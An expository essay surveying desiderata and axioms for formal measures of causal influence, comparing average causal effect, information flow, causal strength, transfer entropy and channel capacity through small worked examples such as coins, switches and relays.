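# Desiderata and Axioms for a Formal Measure of Influence

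## What a measure of influence measures, and what axioms are for

A formal measure of influence is a function that takes a causal or dynamical model and two parts of it, and returns a number for how much the first part affects the second. Epidemiologists and economists use such measures to quantify the effect of a treatment or a policy. Neuroscientists and climate scientists use them to find out which parts of a large system drive which others. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, measured how the El Niño cycle shifts temperatures in the North American Pacific Northwest. AI safety researchers often want to measure power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that recognising an AI system that is amassing power, or tracking how much power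 people retain, requires a way to measure it. A designer might also subtract an impact penalty from an AI system's reward, in proportion to how much the system changes the world, which requires a good measure of that change.

A complete causal model already lets one compute what happens after any intervention, so it is not obvious that anyone also needs a single number for influence. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) reply in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that anyone building such a model must first decide how much detail to keep, and can't sensibly leave out the weak links without a way to distinguish them from the strong ones.

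Many measures of influence exist, and they disagree, sometimes even on systems of two or three variables. Some researchers therefore start by asking what properties a measure should have. A desired property is called a desideratum. It becomes an axiom, or postulate, when it is stated precisely enough to prove results from it.

### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, arrows link variables, never in a loop, and an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y directly. Take two coins. Someone tosses the first, X, fairly. A second person looks at it and lays down the other coin, Y, the same way up nine times in ten and the opposite way up the rest of the time. The graph is X → Y, and X is the only parent (direct cause) of Y. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

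P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xⱼ | paⱼ)

Two heads therefore have probability ½ × 0.9 = 0.45.

A structural equation describes the mechanism itself. It writes a variable as a fixed function of its parents and an independent noise term:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Eⱼ)

For the second coin, E is a slip of the hand that happens one time in ten, and Y equals X unless the slip happens.

An intervention, do(X=x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the product above, one strikes out the factor belonging to that variable and leaves the others alone:

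P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ)) = ∏ P(xⱼ | paⱼ), over every j except i

Someone who sees only that Y shows heads should put the chance that X shows heads at 0.9. Someone who turns Y to heads by hand learns nothing about X, so the chance stays at ½. Setting X to heads, however, makes Y show heads with probability 0.9. The coins are correlated, but the influence runs only from X to Y.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

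Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. For the two coins it is also 0.469 bits, because the only remaining uncertainty is whether the hand slipped.

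Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ ( P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) )

Here the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it is symmetric, so it cannot by itself show which coin follows the other. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), measures the information X provides about Y when Z is already known.

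KL divergence compares two probability distributions:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ ( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence D(P||Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to describe a variable as if it followed Q when it follows P. If P describes a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and Q a fair coin, D(P||Q) is 0.531 bits and D(Q||P) is 0.737 bits, so the order matters. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of X and Y to the one they would have if they were independent.

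### Five candidate measures

The average causal effect is the oldest idea and the plainest. It is the change in the average of Y when one switches X from 0 to 1:

ACE(X→Y) = E(Y | do(X=1)) − E(Y | do(X=0))

With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the two coins give 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, built an interventional counterpart of mutual information, which they called information flow:

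I(X→Y) = Σ P(x) · D( P(Y|do(x)) || M(Y) ), where M(Y) = Σ P(x′) P(Y|do(x′))

M is the average outcome over all settings of X. The measure equals the mutual information that X and Y would share if someone set X from outside, choosing each value as often as it normally occurs.

Causal strength, the measure of Janzing and colleagues, intervenes on an arrow where information flow intervenes on a variable. One imagines the arrow as a wire, cuts it, and feeds the open end with an independent copy of X:

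C(X→Y) = D(P||Q), where Q(y|z) = Σ P(x′) P(y|x′,z)

P is the actual distribution, Q the one after the cut, and z stands for the values of Y's other parents.

Transfer entropy applies to time series, and no intervention enters into it. It is the information that the past of X gives about the present of Y beyond what Y's own past gives:

T(X→Y) = I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y)

Channel capacity, finally, is the largest mutual information that any choice of distribution for X could produce, with the mechanism from X to Y held fixed:

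K(X→Y) = max I(X;Y), over all distributions of X

When X is an agent's actions and Y is a later state of its surroundings, this quantity is called empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero bits if the actions have no effect and log₂ N bits if the agent has perfect control over N distinguishable states.

While the first coin is fair, the four measures in bits all agree. They part once X becomes a loaded coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. (For transfer entropy, imagine repeated rounds in which X is tossed afresh and Y copies the X of the round before.)

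| Measure | X fair | X heads 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Information flow | 0.531 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Causal strength | 0.531 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Transfer entropy | 0.531 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Channel capacity | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

### Which influence?

The second person copies just as faithfully in both columns, but the first coin now hardly varies, so Y has little variation to follow. Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which mutual information measures in a simple case like this, from potential influence, which capacity measures. For example, a night watchman who has the keys to every room but never leaves his chair has considerable potential influence and almost no factual influence.

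Janzing and colleagues prefer the factual kind, because capacity counts the effects of inputs that rarely or never occur, and sparse data provide little information about those. Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) instead deliberately excludes the observed frequencies of causes. The survey *Empowerment* (2013) states explicitly that an agent driven by empowerment works out how it could affect the world but need not then do so. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate the two kinds by showing that the information an agent's actual behaviour sends into its surroundings never exceeds its empowerment. The average causal effect belongs to neither kind, since it compares two chosen settings of X and ignores how often either occurs.

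Direct and total influence can also differ. Ay and Polani describe a source that amounts to a pair of coins. A receiver copies the first coin directly from the source and the second through an intermediary. If both coins are fair and independent, the total information flow is 2 bits. Fixing the intermediary from outside leaves 1 bit, which is the direct flow. Isolating direct influence in general requires fixing every other source or, as Lizier and Prokopenko note in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), at least enough of them to block all the indirect paths.

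The direct part of a flow can exceed the total, as Ay and Polani show with four coins. W is a fair toss, and two people lay coins X and Y the same way up as W. The last coin, Z, shows heads exactly when X and Y differ. X and Y always match, so Z always shows tails and the total flow from W to Z is zero. If we fix Y by hand, W determines Z and the flow is 1 bit. Blocking one channel can therefore increase the information that arrives through another.

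It is also ambiguous whether "influence" refers to the effect of a particular value of the cause or of the variable as a whole. The average causal effect concerns a particular value, while most information-theoretic measures concern the whole variable. Schamberg and colleagues use a lottery to show that the two can give very different answers, both correct. Winning has a large average causal effect on a person's monthly spending, measured in dollars. Across the population, the lottery's effect on spending is close to zero bits, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the variable that records whether a person won. If one ticket in a million wins, that entropy is about 0.00002 bits.

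Schamberg and Coleman (2018), in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, draw a finer distinction, among three kinds of causal question. "Does dieting affect body weight?" is about variables. "Did eating salad cause me to lose weight?" is about two events that both happened, and answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the salad, which nobody observes. They set out to measure something between these two, namely how a particular diet changes the distribution of later weights.

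### Why a natural definition is not enough

A natural way to measure the actual, total influence of one variable on another, in bits, is to take mutual information and replace the observations with interventions. Mutual information has two standard formulas, and the result depends on which one is used. Ay and Polani started from the KL divergence and arrived at information flow. Other researchers started from the drop in entropy, H(Y) − H(Y|X), and arrived at causal information gain. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) confirms that the two measures are distinct.

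In the four-coin example, two definitions that looked equally natural on paper give different values for the influence of X on Z. If we set X by hand, either way, Y still follows the toss W, so Z becomes a fair toss and the information flow is zero. Without the intervention, Z always shows tails and has an entropy of zero. After it, Z has an entropy of 1 bit, so the "gain" is −1 bit.

Transfer entropy has a different problem, which another example from Ay and Polani shows. Two coins start with opposite faces up, and at every step each copies the face the other has just shown. An observer sees heads–tails, tails–heads, heads–tails, and so on. In a second system, each coin turns over at every step regardless of the other. The observer sees the same sequence, so no measure that depends on observed frequencies alone can distinguish the two systems. Transfer entropy is zero in both, because each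 coin's own past already predicts its next face. Information flow is 1 bit for the coins that copy each other and zero for the coins that turn over independently.

Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* argues that measures of causation behave in largely similar ways because researchers have rediscovered the same ingredients many times, above all how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect. That may well be true of most systems, but it doesn't help with the ones above, where somebody has to choose between measures.

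### What axioms can do

At best, a set of axioms singles out one measure. The model for this is Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon wanted a measure H of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities and imposed three requirements. H should change continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, H should grow with their number. And if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the H of the whole should be the weighted sum of the H of the steps. For example, three outcomes with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙ amount to a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice between two outcomes with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓, so the uncertainty must be 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits. Shannon proved that only H = −K Σ p log p meets all three requirements, where the constant K sets the unit.

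Shannon wrote that his theory did not need the theorem, that it lent his definitions "a certain plausibility", and that their real justification was in their implications. Later authors derived entropy from other premises. In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011), Baez, Fritz and Leinster proved that entropy gives the only continuous measure of information loss that adds up over successive steps of processing and averages over random mixtures of processes. Their result also extends to Tsallis entropy, a different quantity, so the uniqueness depends on the exact conditions.

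*An axiomatic characterization of mutual information* (Fullwood, 2021) derives mutual information, up to a constant factor, from six axioms. One of them is symmetry, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). A measure of influence cannot be symmetric, because influence has a direction. But Fullwood points out that the conditional entropy H(Y|X) satisfies the other five axioms, and it measures the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, which is nearly the opposite of influence. So dropping symmetry is not enough to adapt the theorem to causes and effects.

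Axioms more often serve to rule out candidates, which takes only one counterexample. For example, an axiom might require that a measure be zero only when X makes no difference to the distribution of Y. If a drug doubles the spread of patients' blood pressure without changing the average, its average causal effect is zero, so average causal effect violates the axiom. More than one candidate may still remain. In *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020), Ay constructed an information flow that meets Janzing and colleagues' postulates for causal strength and also has a chain rule, which splits the flow from several sources into successive contributions. Ay's earlier measure with Polani had no such rule. Ay left open the extension to general networks, but the result suggests that the postulates do not determine a unique measure. Janzing and colleagues never claimed that every reasonable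 measure must satisfy their postulates.

Axioms can also show that no measure has all the properties one wants. An example from Schamberg and colleagues can be turned into a small proof of this kind. A birth control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which also carries a risk of thrombosis. Suppose the two effects cancel exactly. One would like the total strength of all the pill's paths to be zero, since taking the pill makes no difference to the risk. One might also like a set of arrows with zero strength to contain no arrow with a strength above zero, which is one of the postulates for causal strength. And surely the direct arrow has some strength, because the pill does change the risk when pregnancy is held fixed. No function can satisfy all three demands, so anyone who accepts the argument must drop one of them or use separate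 measures for direct and total influence.

Work on statistical dependence is a more hopeful precedent. *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence* (Ansari and Fuchs, 2026) sets out eight axioms for ranking how strongly one variable depends on others, and constructs a ranking that satisfies all eight. Several existing measures of dependence respect that ranking, so the axioms are compatible but don't determine a single measure. However, dependence is an easier subject than influence because it doesn't involve interventions.

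The criteria that people have proposed for a measure of influence are these:

- Zero influence: the value is zero exactly where the first part has no effect on the second.
- Locality: the strength of an arrow depends only on the variable it points to and that variable's direct causes.
- Invariance: a reparameterisation, such as a logarithm in place of a length, leaves the value unchanged.
- Monotonicity: adding a source or strengthening a link never lowers the value.
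- Additivity: the influences of separate systems, or of successive steps, sum to the influence of the whole.
- Fair division: each of several joint causes receives a definite share of the effect, for instance its Shapley value, an average over all orders of adding the causes.
- Agreement with intuitive cases: the value matches informed judgement on small systems where the answer seems clear.
- Computability: one can calculate the value, or estimate it from data, at a tolerable cost.
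- Robustness: a small error in the model produces only a small error in the value.

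## Zero influence, locality and the postulates for causal strength

The zero-influence criterion requires that a measure be zero where there is no influence and that a value of zero guarantee there is none. Several well-known measures meet the first requirement but fail the second. Janzing and colleagues cared most about the second because they wanted to know which arrows can safely be left out of a causal graph.

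### The five postulates

C(X→Y) denotes the strength of a single arrow, and C(S) denotes the joint strength of a set of arrows S. Janzing and colleagues start from the idea that strength should measure the impact of removing the arrows, and propose five postulates.

- P0, the causal Markov condition: in a causal graph, once we know a variable's parents, it is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it. If C(S) = 0, this must remain true of the observed distribution when we delete the arrows in S from the graph. Otherwise we would have deleted something that the graph needs in order to account for the data.
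- P1, mutual information: if the whole graph is X → Y, then C(X→Y) = I(X;Y). Nothing except the influence of X could have made the two variables dependent, so the amount of dependence is a sensible measure of the influence.
- P2, locality: C(X→Y) depends only on P(Y | parents of Y) and on the joint distribution of those parents. If the causes of X also mattered, the strength of the arrow would depend on how X gets its values, when the question is what passes from X to Y.
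- P3, the quantitative Markov condition: C(X→Y) ≥ I(X;Y | other parents of Y). The arrow is the only possible source of this dependence, so it can't be weaker than the dependence it creates.
- P4, heredity: if S is part of T and C(T) = 0, then C(S) = 0. If we can do without the whole set, we can do without any part of it.

Under P0, a strength of zero for a single arrow implies I(X;Y | other parents of Y) = 0. P3 extends this to nonzero strengths. The converse of P4 does not hold, so arrows that each have zero strength may have a positive strength together.

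### Cutting the arrow

A hallway light Y has two switches, X and Z. The light is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down, so Y = X XOR Z, where XOR means "exclusive or". Two people set the switches independently, and each switch is up half the time. How strong is the arrow from X to Y?

To compute causal strength, we cut the wire from X and feed the loose end at Y a random value from P(X), independently of where the switch really is. The light then follows Q(y|z), the average over these random inputs. Nothing happens to the switches themselves, so the complete distribution after the cut is Q(x,y,z) = P(x,z) Q(y|z), and the KL divergence D(P||Q) becomes:

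C(X→Y) = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ ( P(y|x,z) / Q(y|z) )

With the wire intact, the two switches determine the light, so P(y|x,z) is 1 for every outcome that occurs. After the cut, the light is on half the time whatever the switches do, so Q(y|z) is ½. The strength is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit.

Janzing and colleagues feed the loose end from P(X), even though the other switch might carry information about X. They justify this by imagining an attacker who sits at the cut and wants to hide it. The attacker can watch the wire and learn how often X takes each value, but has no access to the rest of the system. If several wires are cut, each has its own attacker and the attackers don't communicate, so the copies are independent. An earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer preserved the correlations between the copies. Suppose the two switches always match, so that the light is always off. Correlated copies would also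 match, so cutting both wires would change nothing, although cutting just one would make the light come on half the time, which violates P4.

Cutting an arrow leaves the cause unchanged, which is useful when nobody could sensibly intervene on the cause. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, gives audit studies as a real example. Researchers send employers job applications and randomly vary racial cues, such as the applicant's name. This changes the information that reaches the employer without changing anyone's race. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also request it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes.

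The measure is still in use. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which deals with social surveys, computes it for many candidate models and takes a weighted average.

Janzing and colleagues then prove a result, their Theorem 4, that relates causal strength to ordinary conditional mutual information. If Z stands for all the other parents of Y,

C(X→Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + D( P(Y|Z) || Q(Y|Z) )

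This holds because the fraction inside the logarithm above is the product of P(y|x,z)/P(y|z) and P(y|z)/Q(y|z), so its average logarithm is the sum of theirs. The first average is the mutual information, which measures the loss in predictive accuracy from ignoring the arrow and predicting Y from Z alone. The second is the KL divergence, which measures the further change from cutting the arrow. When X and Z are independent, ignoring the arrow and cutting it give the same distribution of Y given Z, so the KL divergence is zero.

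Suppose the person at switch X now tries to match Z and fails one time in ten. The light is on 10% of the time whatever the position of Z. Someone who knows Z has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the light, and learning X removes all of it, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0.469. Cutting the wire changes the probability that the light is on from 10% to 50%, and the KL divergence for this change adds 0.531 bits, so the total is still 1 bit. If X matches Z every time, I(X;Y|Z) is zero and the whole bit comes from the KL divergence.

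P3 follows from Theorem 4 because a KL divergence is never negative. P1 holds because, without Z, the distribution after the cut is P(x)P(y). P2 holds because the cut changes only the factor for Y, so the other factors cancel. Janzing and colleagues derive P0 from a version of Theorem 4 for sets of arrows, and P4 from a separate theorem about such sets.

### Why the other measures fail

The hallway light example is enough to distinguish most of the candidate measures. The table covers three cases, in which someone sets the switches independently, makes X copy Z, or makes Z copy X.

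| Measure of X's influence on the light | Independent switches | X copies Z | Z copies X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, I(X→Y) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Information flow with Z set by hand | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y\|Z) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Causal strength | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With independent switches, the light is on half the time whether we put X up or down, so the average causal effect is zero. Analysis of variance also gives zero, because knowing X does not reduce the variance of Y. But when Z is fixed, the light depends entirely on X. A graph without the arrow from X to Y would make X and Y independent given Z, which they aren't, so both measures violate P0.

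Mutual information can also be positive when there is no arrow from X to Y, because a common cause can make them dependent. Conditioning on the common cause Z removes that dependence, but it may also remove dependence that comes from X's effect on Y. If the direct effect of Z on Y weakens until only Z → X → Y is left, and X is a perfect copy of Z, then by P1 and P2 the strength of X → Y should be I(X;Y), which may be large. But I(X;Y|Z) is zero, because Z determines X.

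Ay and Polani's information flow can be calculated either by letting Z take its natural course or by setting it by hand, and Janzing and colleagues argue that both options fail. Letting Z take its course gives zero for independent switches, for the same reason the average causal effect does. Setting Z by hand gives the right answer for independent switches, but when the switches always match, the result depends on which one copies the other. If X copies Z, fixing Z also fixes X, so nothing can pass from X to the light. If Z copies X, fixing Z leaves X free to vary, and the flow is 1 bit. This violates locality, because the light's wiring and the joint distribution of the switches are the same in both cases. The zero when X copies Z is also hard to accept, since without the wire from X the light would not stay off for both positions of Z.

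Janzing and colleagues concede that the two coins that copy each other perfectly are a somewhat unfair test of transfer entropy, because observation alone can't reveal the copying. They therefore add errors, which make it visible in the data. Suppose each coin copies the other's last face correctly 99 times in 100. The face that Y showed two steps ago went to X and then back to Y. It still predicts Y's present face unless exactly one of the two copies went wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. That leaves 0.140 bits of uncertainty about Y. Knowing the last face of X leaves only 0.081 bits. So:

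T(X→Y) = 0.140 − 0.081 ≈ 0.06 bits

C(X→Y) = 1 − 0.081 ≈ 0.92 bits

Causal strength does not take Y's earlier faces into account because no arrow runs directly from them to Y's present face. As the copying becomes perfect, transfer entropy falls to zero and causal strength rises to 1 bit.

Directed information, a close relative of transfer entropy, also conditions on the whole past of Y, and Janzing and colleagues reject it for the same reason. It remains popular, and *Modeling Systemic Risk* (2023) uses it to identify the financial companies with the most influence on others. The paper counts one company as more influential than another if leaving out its past worsens the forecast more. This is a reasonable way to rank sources of predictive information, but the example of the copying coins shows that such a ranking can be far from the effect of cutting a link.

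### No influence, and a value of zero

P0 is a little weaker than requiring that a value of zero imply no influence. It guarantees only that a graph without the arrow could have produced the same observed distribution. Janzing and colleagues point out that the converse of P0 is false for their measure. If the two switches always match, the light is always off, and a graph without the wire from X can account for that, but the wire still has a strength of 1 bit. This seems causally right to me, since cutting the wire would change what the light does.

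The other demand, that the value be zero wherever there is no influence, is called the sharp null criterion in epidemiology. Díaz says that A has a causal influence on Y if, for at least some individuals, Y would differ between two values of A. A measure satisfies the criterion if it takes its null value, usually zero, whenever there is no such influence. The name comes from Ronald Fisher's "sharp" null hypothesis that a treatment affects nobody, rather than that its average effect is zero. Many measures of total effect satisfy the criterion, because if nobody responds to a treatment, the average response is zero. Causal strength also satisfies it, because if Y's mechanism doesn't use X, feeding it a random copy of X changes nothing.

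The criterion is harder to meet for indirect effects, which reach the outcome through an intermediate variable, or mediator. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Miles (2022) considers it essential for any measure meant to capture mediation and shows that a popular one fails it. That measure gives each person a mediator value drawn at random, first from the values people would have with the treatment and then from those they would have without it, and compares the outcomes.

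Suppose a drug raises a hormone in half of all patients, and the hormone causes recovery only in the other half. The drug then helps nobody through the hormone. But the random draws assign raised hormone levels from the first half to some patients in the second. Half the draws are raised levels and half the patients respond to them, so the measured indirect effect is ½ × ½ = ¼. Drawing separately within each half would make the measured effect zero, but researchers can do this only if they can tell the two kinds of patient apart.

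Díaz proposes a measure that satisfies the sharp null criterion by construction. It replaces A, along every path to Y, with a value drawn at random from people who share the same background characteristics, and compares the joint distribution of A and Y before and after. If A has no influence, the replacement changes nobody's outcome, so the measure is zero. But the measure can also be zero when A has influence, as in the hallway light example. With independent switches, X and the light are independent both before and after the replacement, so comparing their joint distributions gives zero. Janzing and colleagues get 1 bit because they compare the distribution of all the variables, including Z. Díaz compares only A and Y because this allows optimal statistical estimators, which the full comparison would not.

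For dynamical systems, the same demand goes by the name of the principle of nil causality: if the evolution of one component does not depend on another, the information flow from the second to the first is zero. *Assimilative Causal Inference* (2025) requires this of any reliable causal metric, along with asymmetry. Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, objects to postulating a measure and then checking the principle on examples, and derives a measure from entropy instead. In a system of two components, the entropy H₁ of the first changes partly because of the first component itself and partly because of the second:

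dH₁/dt = dH₁*/dt + T(2→1)

H₁* is the first component's own contribution, and the remainder, T(2→1), is the information flow, which is different from the quantity Ay and Polani call by that name. With this definition, nil causality can be proved as a theorem rather than assumed.

Liang (2021), in *Normalized multivariate time series causality analysis and causal graph reconstruction*, goes further and defines one component as a cause of another if and only if the flow is not zero. That takes the converse for granted, and Liang's own formula for linear systems with constant noise shows where it breaks down:

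T(j→i) = aᵢⱼ σᵢⱼ / σᵢᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ is the coefficient with which component j drives component i, σᵢⱼ is their covariance and σᵢᵢ is the variance of i. If the covariance is zero, so is the flow, however large the coefficient. Consider foxes F and rabbits R, measured as deviations from their usual numbers:

dF = (−F + R) dt + noise

dR = (−F − R) dt + noise

Plentiful rabbits make the foxes multiply, plentiful foxes reduce the rabbits, and both populations drift back towards normal. If the two noise terms are independent and equally strong, the two influences push the covariance in opposite directions by the same amount, so in the long run the numbers of foxes and rabbits at any one moment are uncorrelated. Liang's flow is therefore zero in both directions, although releasing extra rabbits would increase the number of foxes. Under the ordinary interventionist meaning of causation, this is a counterexample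 to Liang's conclusion from the formula that causation implies correlation in linear systems.

### A source that never varies

P1 has the awkward consequence that an agent who always takes the same action has no influence. Suppose a controller always opens a valve, and the open valve floods a field. The controller's action X never varies, so I(X;Y) is zero, and by P1 the controller has no influence on the field. Cutting the wire also gives zero, because a random copy of a constant is the same constant. P0 doesn't rule this result out, because the field is always flooded, which is consistent with a graph without the arrow.

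Any agent with a fixed deterministic policy has this problem if it always faces the same situation. If the situation varies and the policy responds to it, the actions vary too, and causal strength can be positive. Conditional mutual information given the situation is still zero, because the situation determines the action. The two measures differ in the same way for the switch that copies its neighbour.

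Janzing and colleagues also interpret causal strength as a degree of control. When the parents of Y are independent, causal strength is C(X→Y) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), which grows with the range of outcomes that X brings about and shrinks with the variation in Y that X can't eliminate. But they cite a definition of perfect control that requires only that some way of setting X would produce every state of Y, with no variation left over. The valve can meet that definition and still have zero causal strength, because the controller never uses the other setting.

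Channel capacity avoids the problem. If opening the valve always floods the field and closing it always keeps the field dry, the capacity is 1 bit however the controller behaves. But this is true even if the controller never opens the valve, so capacity can't distinguish an agent that causes a flood from one that merely could.

Janzing and colleagues object to capacity because it depends on inputs that rarely or never occur, and the same objection applies in part to their own measure. When X always copies Z, computing the effect of a cut requires knowing what the light does when the switches differ, which nobody has observed. Janzing and colleagues assume that such probabilities are well defined, and acknowledge that observational data cannot supply them even when the graph is known.

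In *Maximum and minimum causal effects of physical processes*, Goswami and Chiribella (2024) define another measure of potential influence, the largest change in one physical system that changes in another can induce. They show that in quantum theory this measure is continuous, and faithful in the sense that it is zero only when there is no influence. The average causal effect offers a different solution. It compares an open valve with a closed one, so it counts the flood in full. But someone then has to choose which alternative to compare the actual action with, and that choice is seldom obvious for an agent with thousands of possible actions.

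### Locality and total influence

Under P2, the strength of X → Y measures only X's direct effect on Y. If X affects Y entirely through a third variable, there is no arrow from X to Y, so there is no strength to measure, even if X fully determines Y. For example, a manager who gives every order through a secretary has no direct influence on the staff.

Schamberg and colleagues show that cutting every arrow along the path doesn't always recover the total influence. One of their counterexamples is the birth control pill, whose two effects on thrombosis may cancel, and they note that the method can also fail when there is only one path. For instance, one person chooses the colour of an envelope by tossing a coin, and another tosses a coin to decide whether the letter inside reads "yes" or "no". The recipient reads the letter and ignores the envelope. The arrow from the first person to the letter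 in its envelope has a strength of 1 bit, and so does the arrow from there to the recipient's belief. Cutting both gives 2 bits, even though the first person has no effect on what the recipient believes.

Schamberg and colleagues also complain that causal strength doesn't answer any clear causal question. They prefer to begin with one: how much would setting X to x change the course of nature for Y? Their answer is

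D( P(Y|do(x)) || Σ P(x′) P(Y|do(x′)) )

which compares the outcome under do(x) with the outcome when X takes a value as it naturally would. Averaged over x, this is Ay and Polani's information flow. The complaint about causal strength seems too harsh, though, partly because of a theorem in the same paper. In a graph with only X, Y and Z, causal strength is the average of a similar quantity in which Z stays fixed at the value it happens to have. So it does answer a question, about how much X matters when everything else that acts directly on Y stays put. The random redistribution of vaccines is another way to phrase it.

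Schamberg and colleagues argue against locality with an example. Ann passes a one-bit message to Ben, who passes it to Carl, and each of the two men gets it wrong one time in a hundred. Their formula measures how much Ben influences what Carl ends up with, given what Ann said. It gives 0.004 bits if Ben passed on the message he received, since Carl would almost certainly have ended up with that message anyway, and 5.5 bits if Ben changed it. Schamberg and colleagues describe the faithful relay as a chain reaction that Ann started, and argue that it would be unreasonable to hold Ben responsible for it. The formula violates P2 because its value depends on Ann, who has no direct link to Carl. Causal strength gives the arrow from Ben to Carl 0.92 bits, whatever Ann said.

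Ben changes the message one time in a hundred, so his average influence by Schamberg and colleagues' formula is 0.99 × 0.004 + 0.01 × 5.5 ≈ 0.06 bits. This exactly equals the transfer entropy of the two coins that copy each other with the same error rate, because both numbers measure what a relay contributes beyond the message it received. Transfer entropy therefore correctly measures how much new information enters at each step, and it is wrong about those coins only if the question is what would happen if someone cut the link.

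Janzing and colleagues would probably accept a measure without locality in some cases, since they write that the best way to quantify influence may depend strongly on the purpose. Removing weak arrows from a graph requires locality, because the decision about each arrow should not change with distant parts of the system. But we have to give locality up to measure what an action did to a distant outcome, because that effect depends on every mechanism in between.

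## Invariance to how the variables are described

Invariance makes the strength of an arrow independent of how we write down the variables at either end, just as locality makes it independent of distant parts of the system. If one doctor records a patient's weight in pounds and another in kilograms, a drug's influence on the weight should not depend on whose notes we use.

If f and g are permitted reparameterisations, an invariant measure satisfies

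C(f(X)→g(Y)) = C(X→Y)

Interventions cause no trouble here, because setting X to x and setting f(X) to f(x) are the same act when f is one-to-one. The difficulty is deciding which redescriptions to permit. From the mildest to the most drastic, they are:

- Change of units: multiplying by a constant and perhaps adding another, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- Monotone rescaling: any transformation that keeps the values in order, such as a logarithm.
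- Relabelling: any one-to-one renaming of the values of one variable, even one that scrambles their order.
- Mixing: replacing several variables with combinations from which one can recover the originals, such as two incomes with their sum and difference.
- Splitting and merging: changing the number of variables or of values.

### Rényi's axiom

Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, proposed seven postulates for a measure δ of how strongly two random variables depend on each other. Postulate F is the classic statement of invariance. If f and g each map the real line one-to-one onto itself, then

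δ(f(X), g(Y)) = δ(X, Y)

Rényi's invariance postulate covers every relabelling, apart from some pathological functions that he excludes on technical grounds. His other postulates include symmetry, which a measure of influence cannot have, and a value of zero exactly when the variables are independent.

The ordinary correlation coefficient violates postulate F because it measures how close the data lie to a straight line, and a nonlinear rescaling bends straight lines. It can even be zero when one variable completely determines the other. In Rényi's example, X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = 5X³ − 3X.

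One remedy is to try every rescaling of both variables and take the highest correlation. This "maximal correlation" can't depend on the original scale, because the search covers the same options from any starting point. Rényi shows that it satisfies all seven postulates, but concedes that it is often difficult to calculate. Linfoot's measure, which is based on mutual information and equals √(1 − e^(−2I)) with I in natural units, also satisfies all seven, so the postulates do not single out one measure.

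### A ranking that depends on the scale

Suppose one action raises the number of bacteria in a sample from 1 to 10, and another raises it from 100 to 200. The differences are 9 and 100, so the second action has the larger effect. In logarithms to base 10, the differences are 1 and 0.30, so the first action has the larger effect. Neither scale is wrong, since raw numbers suit someone concerned with the total amount of toxin, and logarithms suit someone who studies growth, because bacterial growth is multiplicative.

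When outcomes are random, even the direction of an effect can depend on the scale. Suppose a treatment leaves either 1 or 100 bacteria with equal probability, and without it there are always 20. The treatment raises the average count from 20 to 50.5 but lowers the average base-10 logarithm from 1.30 to 1. The average causal effect is positive for the count and negative for its logarithm. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation would make it independent of units but would not prevent this reversal.

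### Why mutual information survives and entropy does not

For variables with separate values, such as coins, the formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, which don't change when heads and tails are renamed. For continuous variables, probability density depends on the scale, so a density of 0.5 per metre is 0.005 per centimetre. But the logarithm in KL divergence contains a ratio of two densities, and a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor at each point, so the ratio stays the same. *Relative entropy, Haar measures and relativistic canonical velocity distributions* shows this for coordinate transformations in general. Mutual information is a KL divergence, so it is invariant, and so are causal strength, information flow and transfer entropy. Channel capacity is invariant because the possible distributions of X are the same under any labelling.

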